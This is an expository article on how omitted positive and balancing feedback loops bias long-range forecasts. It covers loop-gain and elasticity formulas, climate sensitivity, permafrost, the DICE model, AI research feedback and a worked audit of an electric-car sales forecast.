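# Omitted positive feedback loops in long-range forecasting models and how to test for them

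## Feedback loops and what it means for a forecast to omit one

In a feedback loop, a change in one quantity alters one or more others, which in turn alter the first. A positive, or reinforcing, loop pushes the first quantity further in the direction it initially moved, while a negative, or balancing, loop pushes it in the opposite direction. "Positive" and "negative" do not mean good and bad here. For example, a bank run is positive feedback, and a thermostat works by negative feedback.

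Long-range forecasts of sea level, energy prices or computer capabilities mostly come from models, and the people who build them decide which feedback loops to include. If they leave out a real positive loop, the model can change more slowly than the world does and so predict events too late. Leaving out a negative loop can make the predicted dates too early. Some omissions matter little, either because the loop is weak or because the forecast already includes its effect in some other way.

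### A noisy restaurant and a glass of water

A noisy restaurant is an everyday example of a positive feedback loop. People raise their voices to be heard, a response known as the Lombard effect (*Restaurant acoustics*, 2019), and this makes the room noisier. Halving the number of people talking would cut the noise by 3 decibels if the rest kept talking at the same volume. Odeon's *Restaurant acoustics*, a page by a maker of acoustics software, puts the cut at 6 decibels when the Lombard effect is included.

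Those two figures imply that diners speak up by about half a decibel for every decibel of extra noise. Doubling the number of talkers directly adds 3 decibels. Everyone then speaks up by half of that, which adds another 1.5 decibels, and the process repeats, so the total increase, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, converges to 6 decibels. The fraction of each increase that feeds back into the next, here one half, is the loop gain (f), and the final response is the initial response divided by 1 − f.

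*Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) illustrates a balancing loop with a person filling a glass of water. The person watches the water level and gradually closes the tap as the water nears the rim, until the flow stops.

### Stocks, boundaries and errors

The water in the glass is a stock, an amount that has built up over time. The water coming out of the tap is a flow, which changes the stock by some amount each second. Forrester compares stocks to a company's balance sheet and flows to its profit and loss statement. The simplest kind of growing loop forms when a stock feeds its own inflow. An MIT OpenCourseWare teaching text gives the example of bacteria in a flask: the more there are, the more new ones appear each hour.

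People often confuse stocks and flows. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002) describes an exercise in which MIT graduate students saw a graph of the water running into and out of a bathtub and had to draw the level in the tub. Only 36% got it right, and many drew a level that copied the shape of the flow. The mistake matters in forecasting because a rising total is no evidence that the feedback loop behind it is still getting stronger. A stock keeps rising as long as its inflow exceeds its outflow, even while the inflow shrinks.

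An exogenous input comes from outside a model's boundary, as a number or curve that the modeller types in, and the model's results cannot change it. The model calculates an endogenous variable itself, so its other results can change that variable. Ford (2019) makes the same distinction in *A system dynamics glossary*. Richardson points out in *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking* that if all the causes are inside the boundary, they must form loops, and if there are no loops, every cause leads back to something outside. An exogenous input is therefore a place where the modeller may have cut a loop. For example, if the modeller types in the price of solar panels for each year, sales of panels in the model cannot lower the price.

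An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, other things held fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.4% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.4. If the true figure is 0.6, a model that uses 0.4 has the right relation but the wrong number. A structural error is a missing or wrong relation, such as a model having no term for each discovery making the next one harder to find. Sterman judges that results are usually far more sensitive to choices such as where to draw the model's boundary than to the values of the numbers, and that modellers rarely check this. This is one experienced modeller's opinion, not a measurement, but if it is right, refining the numbers may do little for a forecast with a missing loop.

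A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. The Greenland ice sheet may have one. As its surface melts, it sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. Winkelmann, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP)*, expect the transition to take centuries to millennia at moderate levels of warming. Crossing a tipping point can therefore determine a system's eventual state long before the system reaches it.

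### Four kinds of omission

People who say a model leaves out a feedback can be describing any of four situations, and the restaurant example can illustrate all of them. Suppose a planner wants to know how much louder the room gets when twice as many people talk, and the true answer is 6 decibels.

| Situation | The planner's model | Its answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop absent | The physics of sound alone; nobody speaks up | 3 dB | Add the loop |
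| Loop present but too weak | Diners speak up by 0.2 dB per extra decibel, when the true figure is 0.5 | 3.75 dB | Raise its strength |
| Loop absent from the equations but at work in the data | A line fitted to readings from busy evenings | 6 dB | None |
| Loop weak in the fitted period, stronger later | A line fitted to readings from evenings too quiet for anyone to speak up | 3 dB | Add the strengthening |

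Some climate models omit the feedback loop from permafrost, the frozen soil of the Arctic. Warming thaws the soil, microbes turn its carbon into carbon dioxide and methane, and these gases cause more warming. In *Earth system models must include permafrost carbon processes*, Schädel, Rogers and colleagues report how many Earth system models, the large simulations that link climate to oceans, land and living things, included permafrost carbon. None did in the generation known as CMIP5, and 2 of 11 did in the sixth assessment report of the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel.

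The loop is probably too weak even in the two models that include it. They simulate gradual thaw from the top down, but ice-rich ground can also slump and thaw abruptly. Schädel and colleagues cite estimates that abrupt thaw could raise permafrost carbon emissions by up to 40% and effectively double their warming effect, because so much of the extra carbon is released as methane. The two models also share the same land component, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

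Engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. A trend line through past chip performance has no term for this feedback loop, but every data point already includes its effect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, remark that most technologies arguably have feedback of some kind, so trend lines must often omit a loop whose effect is already in the data.

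A fitted trend that already includes a loop's effect needs no correction for it. If a quantity grows by 20% a year, with 12 percentage points coming from outside effort and 8 from a loop, an analyst who fits the trend gets 20% without knowing the split, and forecasts a tenfold rise in 12.6 years. A critic who notices that the model has no loop and adds 8 points counts the loop twice, which raises growth to 28% and wrongly moves the tenfold rise up to 9.3 years.

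Now suppose that the loop doubles in strength just after the data end, from 8 points to 16. Growth from then on really is 28%, the right answer is 9.3 years, and the fitted trend is more than three years late. The same adjustment that spoils the other forecast corrects this one, even though the past data are identical. The analyst cannot tell which case applies from how well the line fits, and needs evidence about the links of the loop themselves. Sterman complains that many modellers rely too heavily on reproducing history. Even where the trend needs no correction, it holds only while the outside effort and the loop both continue as before.

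Sterman's criticism of DICE, an early model of climate and the economy by the economist William Nordhaus, gives an example of a loop that strengthens later. Nordhaus used past data to estimate that 64% of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air, and he treated the rest as permanently removed. The model then removed the carbon dioxide in the air at a constant rate, over an average of 120 years. But carbon-cycle models show that uptake slows as forests and oceans fill up and the planet warms, so more carbon dioxide in the air leads to slower removal, which leaves still more in the air. An estimate fitted to past data captures this loop only to the extent that it operated in the past. Nordhaus's later model, RICE, did conserve carbon, though Sterman still thought it too optimistic.

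A tipping point can produce an extreme version of the same problem, because the feedback that drives the change may barely show in the data until the system crosses the threshold. A trend fitted to past AI progress also has this problem if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the loop by which AI speeds up AI research has recently grown stronger.

### Why modellers leave loops out

Few of these omissions are careless. Often the data do not exist. For permafrost, Schädel and colleagues list poor maps of ground ice and large gaps in data from Siberia. They also say that most grants last three years, which is too short for a young researcher to rebuild part of an Earth system model and produce results with it. They are arguing for more funding, but their complaint is specific enough to be credible. Computing time also limits long simulations, and Winkelmann and colleagues know of very few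 ice-sheet studies that cover the centuries or millennia over which tipping would occur.

Other loops are omitted because they cross disciplines. Sterman recounts that before models like DICE, climate modellers took greenhouse gas concentrations as given, carbon-cycle modellers took emissions as given, and economists' growth models left out the climate. Each boundary made sense to the people working within it, but no discipline modelled the whole loop from the economy to the climate and back. DICE has faults, but it did include that loop.

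Models sometimes omit a feedback loop because there is no agreed equation for it. The small climate model FaIR, in its version 1.6.2, omits both permafrost thaw and Amazon forest dieback. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) adds those two loops on the grounds that the science and methods are good enough, but describes the result as only a partial representation of the feedbacks in the literature. GESDA's *Tipping element modelling and forecasting* rates the Greenland ice sheet among the best-modelled tipping systems and the Amazon as a much bigger challenge.

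A modeller may also leave things out on purpose. Forrester left the suburbs out of his model of a decaying city because he wanted to know whether a city could decay through its own internal workings. Critics objected, but Richardson argues that a wider boundary would have hidden the answer.

Forrester objected to leaving out a variable for lack of numerical data. In a passage that Sterman quotes, he wrote that doing so gives the variable zero effect, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". This is slightly too strong, because zero is a fair central guess when nobody knows whether an effect speeds things up or slows them down. The mistake in that case is to attach no uncertainty to the guess. Forrester's argument is stronger when the direction is known, as with carbon from thawing permafrost.

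### Why a positive loop need not run away

A positive feedback loop grows without limit only if its gain reaches 1. The restaurant gets 6 decibels louder and stays there, because each round of speaking up is smaller than the last. The climate behaves in much the same way. On the website Skeptical Science, King shows the temperature levelling off after several rounds, even with feedback strong enough to triple the initial rise, which corresponds to a loop gain of two thirds. King was answering sceptics who argue that if warming fed on itself, the Earth would have overheated long ago.

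A quantity that grows every year doesn't settle at a level, so the relevant measure is its percentage growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues add up the strength of all the loops into a total elasticity (E), which is the percentage increase in the absolute rate of improvement when the level already reached rises by 1%. If E is below 1, percentage growth fades unless outside inputs keep increasing. If E is exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Growth sustains its own acceleration only if E is above 1, when the percentage rate rises with the level reached even though outside inputs stay fixed. They cite earlier research that found E to be well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so a technology can help improve itself for decades and still need ever more researchers to maintain its growth rate.

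Balancing loops can also come to dominate positive ones. American oil production grew for about a century as better exploration and drilling uncovered more oil. Sterman reports that estimates of the total recoverable oil in the lower 48 states rose from under 20 billion barrels in 1910 to as high as 600 billion by 1960. By then the easy finds were running out, and each new well was yielding less for the effort. Production peaked in 1970 and then declined for decades, and the estimates fell by more than half. A forecaster in 1960 who added the loop from technology to production but left out depletion would have made the forecast worse.

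### The order of work

The sensible order is to list the loops, calculate how much each could move the forecast date, test the ones that matter, and only then state the forecast. The calculation comes first because tests take a lot of work, and a loop that could move the date by only a few weeks is hardly worth testing. The list has to include balancing loops, or every correction will push the date in the same direction.

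The cases come from four fields. Researchers studying climate tipping points can run the same model with a loop switched on and then off, and compare the results. For ice sheets, the loop is the collapse of tall marine ice cliffs, which is disputed but can be checked against past sea levels and the physics of ice. Solar power has a long record of published forecasts to compare with what happened, and a familiar loop in which sales lower prices and lower prices increase sales. AI progress is the least settled case, because the loop in which AI speeds up AI research seems to have started but its strength is still disputed.

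## How much a missing loop moves the forecast date

Some quantities settle at a new level after an outside push, as the Earth's temperature does, while others keep growing, as software efficiency has. For each kind, a short formula converts a rough estimate of a loop's strength into a change in the forecast.

### Systems that settle

Let R₀ be the response that the push would produce without loops, and R the final response with them. Every unit of final response comes back as f further units, so R = R₀ + fR. Collecting the R terms gives R(1 − f) = R₀, and so the formula behind the restaurant's 6 decibels:

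R = R₀ / (1 − f)

Omitting a positive feedback loop causes a larger percentage error when the system's other positive loops are stronger. A loop gain of 0.6 multiplies the initial response by 2.5, and a gain of 0.7 multiplies it by 3.33. If the true gain is 0.7 and a modeller leaves out a loop worth 0.1, the calculated response is a quarter too small. In a system with no other loops, the same omission would make it only 10% too small.

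*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) applies the formula to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedback, the warming would be about 1.2 °C. In one set of climate models the paper draws on, the average loop gains are 0.42 for water vapour (combined with changes in how temperature falls with height), 0.17 for clouds and 0.11 for the reflectivity of the Earth's surface. The gains add up to 0.70, so the warming is 1.2 / (1 − 0.70) = 4.0 °C.

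Although the loops' gains are additive, the warming they cause is not. Acting alone, the reflectivity loop would add only 0.15 °C, so a modeller who tested it in isolation might well have dropped it. But removing it from the full set lowers the total warming from 4.0 to 2.9 °C.

### Why the errors run upward

Raising f changes the multiplier more than lowering it by the same amount. When f is 0.6, the multiplier is 2.5. Lowering f by 0.1 reduces the multiplier to 2.0, while raising f by 0.1 increases it to 3.33. Roe and Baker illustrate this with a bell curve for f that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The mean gives 3.4 °C of warming, one standard deviation below it gives 2.5 °C, and one above gives 5.5 °C. The slope of 1/(1 − f) is 1/(1 − f)², so the error in the multiplier is roughly the small error in f times the square of the multiplier, or about nine times the error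 in f when the multiplier is 3.

Their formula also implies that the loops with the most uncertain gains most deserve study, because an error of 0.05 in a loop's gain affects the forecast equally whether the loop is weak or strong. In the models above, clouds have a much smaller gain than water vapour but nearly twice the spread, 0.11 against 0.06, so clouds contribute more of the uncertainty. Adding an omitted loop also raises the top of the range more than the bottom. In *Missing feedbacks, asymmetric uncertainties, and the underestimation of future warming* (2006), a carbon-cycle loop changes a range of 1.5–4.5 °C to 1.6–6.0 °C.

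Roe and Baker concluded from this skew that better knowledge of the feedbacks would hardly narrow the range of warming. Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009), in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable*, accepted the magnification of errors but rejected this conclusion. Roe and Baker had looked at the probability of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C, which stays between 0.18 and 0.20 as the standard deviation of f doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. But the probability of landing in a fixed interval above the centre first rises and then falls as a distribution widens, so it can stay flat while the distribution gets much wider. Hannart and colleagues instead measured the width of the middle half of the distribution and found that it shrinks roughly in proportion to the uncertainty in f. Their argument is stronger, and it implies that measuring a loop more precisely does narrow the forecast range.

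Zaliapin and Ghil (2010) raised a second objection in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*. They argued that the infinity at f = 1 comes from assuming that every degree of warming triggers the same amount of feedback. They added a term, a(ΔT)², to let the feedback change with the warming ΔT. If a is positive, the warming stays finite even at f = 1, and if a is large enough, most of the skew disappears.

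In their *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, Roe and Baker (2011) collected values of *a* from published climate models and found that they were typically between −0.06 and 0.06. Removing much of the skew would take a positive value almost ten times as large. Putting 0.06 into Zaliapin and Ghil's own equation gives about 8 °C of warming at *f* = 1, which is finite but still large. In their *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity”*, Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) disputed how Roe and Baker had calculated *a*, but agreed that in the simple formula any broad and symmetric spread in *f* skews the warming upward. A narrow spread, or one with its long tail towards low values, does not necessarily do so.

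Later evidence suggests that the feedback changes with temperature, mostly strengthening as the climate warms. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues report in *Climate sensitivity increases under higher CO2 levels due to feedback temperature dependence* that in 13 of 14 climate models, each further doubling of carbon dioxide brings more warming than the last. Earlier, Bloch-Johnson, Pierrehumbert and Abbot (2015) found in *Feedback temperature dependence determines the risk of high warming* that for some parameter choices, the strengthening feedback makes the climate jump to a warmer state after only one or two doublings. A constant f is therefore more likely to understate the response to a large push than to overstate it.

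The skew in the response need not carry over to the forecast date. Suppose an outside push grows steadily, enough to raise a quantity by 0.01 a year without any loops, and the quantity responds without delay. The quantity then reaches 1 after 100 × (1 − f) years, which is 50 years at f = 0.5, 40 at 0.6 and 30 at 0.7, so an error of 0.1 in f moves the date by 10 years, whatever the value of f.

### Systems that grow

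For a quantity that keeps growing, let x be its level, starting at 1, and let outside inputs stay fixed. The growth equation is

dx/dt = g · x^E

Here g is the growth rate at the start and E is the total elasticity. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g · x^(E − 1). As x grows, percentage growth therefore fades if E is below 1, holds steady if E equals 1, and accelerates if E is above 1.

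To find when x reaches a target X, put everything containing x on one side, x^(−E) dx = g dt, and integrate from 1 to X:

t = (X^(1 − E) − 1) / (g(1 − E)), or t = ln X / g when E is exactly 1

Suppose a quantity initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year (g = ln 2 ≈ 0.693), and the target is 1,000.

| E | Level after 1 year | Level after 3 years | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to infinity |
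|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.88 | 5.0 | 33.4 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.95 | 6.6 | 14.4 | never |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 8.0 | 9.97 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 1.3 | 2.18 | 26.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

At E = 0.9, growth slows too gradually to be called a stall, but by the time x reaches 1,000, each doubling takes two years, compared with six months at E = 1.1.

All five rows start from the same growth rate, because the observed rate already includes whatever the loops contribute at the start. The rows differ in how the growth rate changes as x rises.

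Nothing measurable becomes infinite, so the last column is not a forecast. Some condition behind the equation must fail first: an input runs short, an efficiency nears its physical limit, or the loop weakens. The equation is useful only for targets that the system could reach before that happens. At E = 1.1, the equation reaches the target of 1,000 halfway through the time it takes to reach infinity. At E = 1.3, it reaches the target so close to the time of infinity that the 4.2-year estimate deserves little trust.

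*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies a version of this equation to fully automated AI research. In its model, the growth rate of software efficiency A is proportional to A^(−β) times research effort raised to the power λ. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Then E = 1 + λ − β, so E exceeds 1 exactly when λ/β does. Epoch AI cautions that the model assumes thinking alone drives progress. If research also needs experiments, and better software does not greatly reduce the resources they need, the loop is weaker than the model implies.

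### Why early data hide the loop

After one year, the level at E = 1.1 is 2.05, compared with 2 under plain exponential growth. Few measurements of technological progress are precise enough to detect a 2.5% gap. After three years the level is 10.3 rather than 8, but an analyst does not know in advance to compare it with 8 and may conclude that the quantity simply doubles every 10.7 months.

A straight line from 1 to 10.3 on a logarithmic chart fits those three years well. The true curve is at most 7% below it, a gap that ordinary measurement error can easily hide. But the extended line reaches 1,000 after 8.9 years, 1.7 years later than the correct answer of 7.2.

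Waiting makes faster-than-exponential growth easier to distinguish from steady doubling, but it leaves less warning time. After five years, the level at E = 1.1 is about 70, compared with 32 under steady doubling, and only 2.2 years of warning remain.

### Several loops, and inputs that grow

Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's contribution to E by multiplying the elasticities of its links. Suppose 1% more efficient algorithms make an AI system 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.4%. The loop then contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. One weak link can make the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. If the other loops contribute a total of 0.9, adding this one raises E to 1.1 and halves the time to reach 1,000, from 14.4 years to 7.2.

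Omitted loops that are each small can have a large effect together. Two omitted loops of 0.1 each would have the same effect as a single loop of 0.2. Adding the first to the model would bring the forecast date forward by 4.4 years, and adding the second would bring it forward by another 2.8. Growth would sustain its own acceleration only with both loops included.

Where E is below 1, steady growth needs outside inputs that keep rising. If improvement is proportional to inputs that grow at a rate n, the percentage growth rate of x is proportional to those inputs times x^(E − 1). For this rate to hold steady, the growth of the inputs must exactly offset the drag from x, which requires

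growth rate of x = n / (1 − E)

This has the same form as the gain formula. With inputs growing at 10% a year, x grows at 25% a year when E is 0.6 and at 33% when E is 0.7. Once growth has settled at the new rate, raising E from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the time to any later target by a quarter. This correction applies to a model that calculates growth from its inputs, not to a fitted trend that already includes the loop.

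Cunningham and colleagues use a version of this relation in reverse to estimate the return to research. They divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, so they do not need to measure each elasticity separately.

### Slow loops

So far every loop has acted immediately. Suppose instead that the extra 0.1 in the E = 1.1 example works through a factory that takes years to build, so that growth today depends partly on the value of x some years ago. With no delay, x reaches 1,000 after 7.2 years. It takes about 8.3 years with a two-year delay and about 9.3 with a five-year delay. With a ten-year delay, x reaches 1,000 at 9.97 years, before the loop has any effect, so a model without the loop gives the correct date.

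A loop slower than the forecast period can therefore be left out of the model for that forecast, even if it matters a lot later. On the Greenland ice sheet, for example, melting lowers the surface, which leads to more melting. Including this loop adds little to a forecast for 2050 but is worthwhile in one for the year 3000. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the larger economic loops, in which AI raises output and output pays for more computers, from their main calibration partly because those loops are slower.

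A slow process elsewhere in the system can also delay the effect of a fast loop. The oceans, for example, take up heat, which delays and reduces warming at the surface. Baker and Roe (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come*, represent this as a temporary negative feedback. Warming in a given decade can therefore be well below what 1/(1 − f) implies, even when f is right.

### Accelerations that run out

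An elasticity measured today may change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of its own development more than others. One reason is that some improvements are tightly limited. For example, code that runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

Another reason is that the parts AI cannot improve eventually use most of the compute. Suppose a computation has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only the second. At first, making the second step 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once the second step is nine times as efficient, it uses only a tenth of the total compute, and another 1% gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%. However efficient the second step becomes, the whole computation can never be more than twice as efficient as it was at the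 start.

Even a short spurt can move a forecast date by years. Suppose E is 1.3 until x reaches 10, which takes 2.4 years, and 0.9 from then on. The quantity then reaches 1,000 after 6.6 years. An analyst who measures E during the spurt and assumes it will last predicts 4.2 years, which is 2.4 years too early. Another analyst, who expects the spurt to end and uses 0.9 throughout, predicts 14.4 years, which is 7.8 years too late. The second analyst is right about the long run but makes the larger error because the spurt doubles the quantity's proportional growth rate before the slowdown begins.

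### Slow approaches to a threshold

The same loop can shift the date a quantity crosses a threshold by weeks or decades, depending on how fast the quantity is changing as it nears the threshold. If a quantity doubles every year, raising it by 10% makes it cross the threshold about seven weeks earlier.

A tank that gains 102 litres a year, loses 100, and needs 100 more litres to overflow will do so in 50 years. A loop that raises the inflow by 2% doubles the net gain, so the tank overflows in about 25 years instead. Even a weak loop can matter when a stock changes by a small difference between two large flows.

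The crossing date is even more sensitive to f when the quantity is levelling off near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, and a constant outside push starts abruptly and would raise the quantity by 0.42 without feedback. With f = 0.60, the quantity levels off at 1.05. If it closes 63% of the remaining distance every 30 years, it crosses the threshold after 91 years. Raising f to 0.62 raises the final level to 1.11 and shortens the crossing time to 74 years, even after accounting for the slower settling that stronger feedback causes. Lowering f to 0.58 lowers the final level to exactly 1.00, so the quantity approaches the threshold but never reaches it.

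Nobody knows the gain of a real climate feedback to within 0.02. With that much uncertainty, a single forecast year is nearly meaningless, and the useful figure is the probability that the threshold is crossed at all.

### Omitted balancing loops

A balancing loop has a minus sign in both formulas. In the climate example with a steadily growing push, a modeller who leaves out a balancing loop of 0.1 predicts 40 years instead of the correct 50.

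For a growing quantity, missing a balancing loop causes a larger error in the forecast date than missing a positive loop of the same size. A forecaster who assumes E = 1 and misses a positive loop of 0.1 predicts that the quantity will reach 1,000 after 10 years, which is 2.8 years too late because it does so after 7.2. Missing a balancing loop of 0.1 makes the forecast 4.4 years too early. With loops of 0.3, the forecast is 5.8 years too late if the missing loop is positive and 23 years too early if it is balancing. Symmetric uncertainty about E therefore gives a range of dates with a long tail on the late side, even though the range of levels at any fixed date has its long tail at the top.

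If a model omits a positive loop and a balancing loop that are equally strong and act equally fast, the two errors cancel and the forecast date is right. If the positive loop acts faster, as when new mines relieve a shortage faster than the good ore runs out, the model's dates are too late for near targets. They may be about right, or too early, for distant ones, because the balancing loop has had time to catch up.

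## Listing the loops a model leaves out

The formulas for gain and elasticity only help with loops that somebody has noticed. To find the others, an auditor starts with the numbers the modeller typed in.

### The procedure

1. Write down every exogenous input, including the constants.
2. Ask of each one whether the forecast quantity could change it within the forecast period. If it could not, leave it as an input.
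3. If it could, write out the path back to the forecast quantity, link by link. If nobody can explain one of the links, the path is only a guess.
4. Record the loop's sign, delay and rough strength, the evidence for each link, and whether the data behind the forecast already include its effect.
5. Go through the list again, looking only for balancing loops.
6. Rank the loops by how far each would probably move the forecast date, and test from the top.

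For step 1, system dynamics modellers use a model boundary chart, which lists the endogenous, exogenous and excluded variables. The list of excluded variables is the hardest to fill in because, as Sterman points out, the most important assumptions are often ones that the modellers don't know they have made. He repeats the modeller Barry Richmond's advice to "challenge the clouds". In a stock-and-flow diagram, a cloud at the end of a pipe stands for a source that never runs out or a sink that never fills. A sales model that draws its customers from a cloud has an infinite supply of buyers.

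In step 2, the forecast quantity's influence on an input counts only if it is large enough to move the predicted date. Sterman says that almost nothing is exogenous, and cites research linking weekday air pollution to wetter weekends on the US East Coast. A forecast of car sales can still treat rain as an input, because any effect of car sales on rain or of rain on car sales is far too small to move the date.

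An input is most suspect when the model is supposed to help explain it. In the 1970s, the US government used an energy model called PIES to compare energy strategies, partly by their effect on economic growth. But growth was an input to PIES, so even a complete embargo on imported oil would not have reduced growth in the model.

### Looking for loops on both sides

Two groups of experts can leave out opposite halves of the same system. Sterman's example is mineral resources. The energy economist Morris Adelman wrote in 1993 that minerals "are inexhaustible and will never be depleted". In his account, investment keeps topping up proven reserves. When reserves fall, prices rise, so buyers switch to substitutes and companies explore more. Both balancing loops are real, but Adelman left out depletion, the loop that ended the long growth of American oil production.

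Some geological models had the opposite fault. They left out the effect of higher prices on exploration, invention and substitution, and calculated how long a resource would last from fixed assumptions about technology and extraction. An economist checking Adelman's model for missing price effects would have found little wrong, as would a geologist checking whether the geological models included depletion.

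A simple way to find balancing loops is to ask what each positive loop uses up. Growing sales use up willing buyers, good sites, skilled workers and cheap ore. Most of these limits have little effect early on, so past data often contain little sign of them.

### Why stocks and flows must stay apart

Many people sketch loops as causal-loop diagrams, in which arrows join words. A common style labels each arrow S if the two quantities change in the same direction and O if they change in opposite directions. Richardson argues in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* that these labels are wrong wherever a flow feeds a stock, an objection he first made in the 1970s and published again in 1986.

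Richardson's example is a disease from which nobody recovers. The arrow from the infection rate to the number of sick people carries an S. Late in the epidemic the infection rate falls, but the number of sick people keeps rising because every new infection adds to it. The S wrongly implies that the number falls with the rate. Richardson argues that every loop in a complete model contains at least one stock, so at least one arrow in each loop has a misleading label.

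The labels are correct if the modeller defines them against what would otherwise have happened. With fewer infections, for example, there are fewer sick people than there would have been. Richardson accepts that this works, but thinks it hides the main point, which is that infection moves people from one stock to another. He prefers to put boxes around the stocks and use plus and minus signs, because a plus can also mean "adds to". He advises beginners to find the sign of each link separately, by imagining an increase at the start of the arrow, before tracing the whole loop.

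The mistake can badly distort a forecast. Suppose that battery prices depend on how many electric cars the industry has ever built, and that sales drop from 10 million a year to 8 million. The total number built still grows by 8 million that year, so batteries keep getting cheaper, only more slowly. A modeler who relies on the S and O labels might instead conclude that experience shrinks and batteries get more expensive, which would cut sales again.

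Cunningham and colleagues cite Richardson's 1986 paper for how they draw their diagrams of AI research. Arrows show relations that hold at each moment, and triangles show flows building up into stocks, so each diagram matches exactly one set of equations.

### An audit of an electric-car forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when annual sales of electric cars will reach five times today's level. Annual sales currently equal a fifth of all the electric cars ever built. Rising incomes and a wider choice of models would increase sales by 10% a year if battery prices stayed the same. The forecaster enters the battery price as an input. These numbers are invented.

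Car sales can change battery prices, because manufacturers get better at making batteries as they make more of them. Suppose the price falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a pattern known as an experience curve. Since 2^(−0.32) = 0.8, 1% more cumulative output lowers the price by about 0.32%. If the elasticity of car sales to the battery price is −1.5, sales rise by

−0.32 × −1.5 = 0.48%

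Annual sales are the rate at which cumulative output grows, so the loop contributes 0.48 to the total elasticity, E. That is far below the 1 needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

The loop still changes the date a lot. If the forecaster holds the battery price constant, sales take 16.9 years to grow fivefold. With the loop included, they take 8.5 years, because the loop nearly doubles the growth rate.

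If the forecaster had instead entered a price that falls by 6.2% a year, the rate at which the loop initially lowers it, the forecast would be 8.4 years, almost the same as with the loop. Even if outside demand turned out to grow by 15% a year, the forecast would be 6.8 years with the entered price and 6.5 with the loop. Omitting the same loop causes an error of eight years in one forecast and about three months in the other, so the audit has to record what the input already includes.

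The elasticities must also refer to the right quantities. If −1.5 is the response to the price of the whole car, and the battery makes up a third of that price, the loop contributes only 0.16, not 0.48. If the forecast is for a country that buys 5% of the world's electric cars, its own sales have little effect on world battery output, and the 0.48 falls to about 0.02.

The table adds three more loops. Its last column shows how long sales take to grow fivefold when each loop is added separately to the battery loop, ignoring delays.

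| Exogenous input | Path back to sales | Strength | Delay | Evidence to look for | Already in the sales trend? | Years to fivefold sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery price | More output, cheaper batteries, more sales | +0.48 | 1–2 years | Battery prices and output; sales after price changes | Yes, if prices fell in the fitted period | 8.5 |
| Number of chargers | More cars on the road, more chargers, easier ownership, more sales | +0.10 | 2–3 years | Sales before and after chargers open | Partly | 7.4 |
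| Mineral prices | More sales, dearer minerals, dearer batteries, fewer sales | −0.15 | Months, easing when new mines open | Prices in earlier surges; costs of new mines | Only if demand strained supply | 10.2 |
| Grid capacity | More cars charging, overloaded local lines, longer waits for connections, fewer sales | −0.05, or −0.20 once lines are full | Years | Spare capacity; waiting times | Barely | 9.1 to 11.3 |

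The mineral loop needs a different calculation from the rest because it runs from this year's sales back to this year's sales, without a stock of cars in between. If 1% more sales raises mineral prices by 0.5%, and minerals account for a fifth of the battery price, batteries cost 0.1% more and sales fall by 0.15%. The loop gain is −0.15, so the loop divides the percentage response of sales to everything else by 1.15.

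After the battery loop, grid capacity deserves the most attention. It has little effect while the lines have room, but it could delay the date by almost three years if they are already full. Finding out how much room they have would therefore improve the forecast more than refining the charger estimate. With all four loops included, sales take 9.6 years to grow fivefold if the grid effect is weak and 11.7 years if it is strong.

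### Adding a loop and running the model again

A loop on the list matters only if including it would change the forecaster's conclusion. System dynamics modellers check this with a boundary-adequacy test. Jay Forrester and Peter Senge included it in a set of 17 tests in 1980. *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling* describes the set as covering a model's structure, behaviour and policy implications, and Forrester and Senge proposed a version of the boundary test for each. Sterman's 2000 textbook, which reduced the set to 12, treats the three versions as parts of a single test of whether the important variables are endogenous, whether a wider boundary changes the model's behaviour, and whether it changes the policy advice.

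To run the test, the modeller writes down the conclusion, adds the loop, reruns the model and compares the results. A model fitted to past data needs refitting before the comparison, or the new loop may add growth that the old numbers already included.

Suppose a power company only wants to know whether electric-car sales will grow fivefold within 12 years. If the model holds the battery price constant, the answer is no. Adding the battery loop changes it to yes. Adding the charger loop as well means sales reach that level a year sooner, but the answer is still yes, so this company can leave chargers out, though a company deciding how many chargers to build would need to include them.

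Sterman reports a test of this kind on DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy, in which forests and oceans could absorb unlimited carbon. When Tom Fiddaman, another system dynamics modeller, limited how much they could absorb, the same emissions caused more warming. This weakened Nordhaus's conclusion that the best carbon tax was low.

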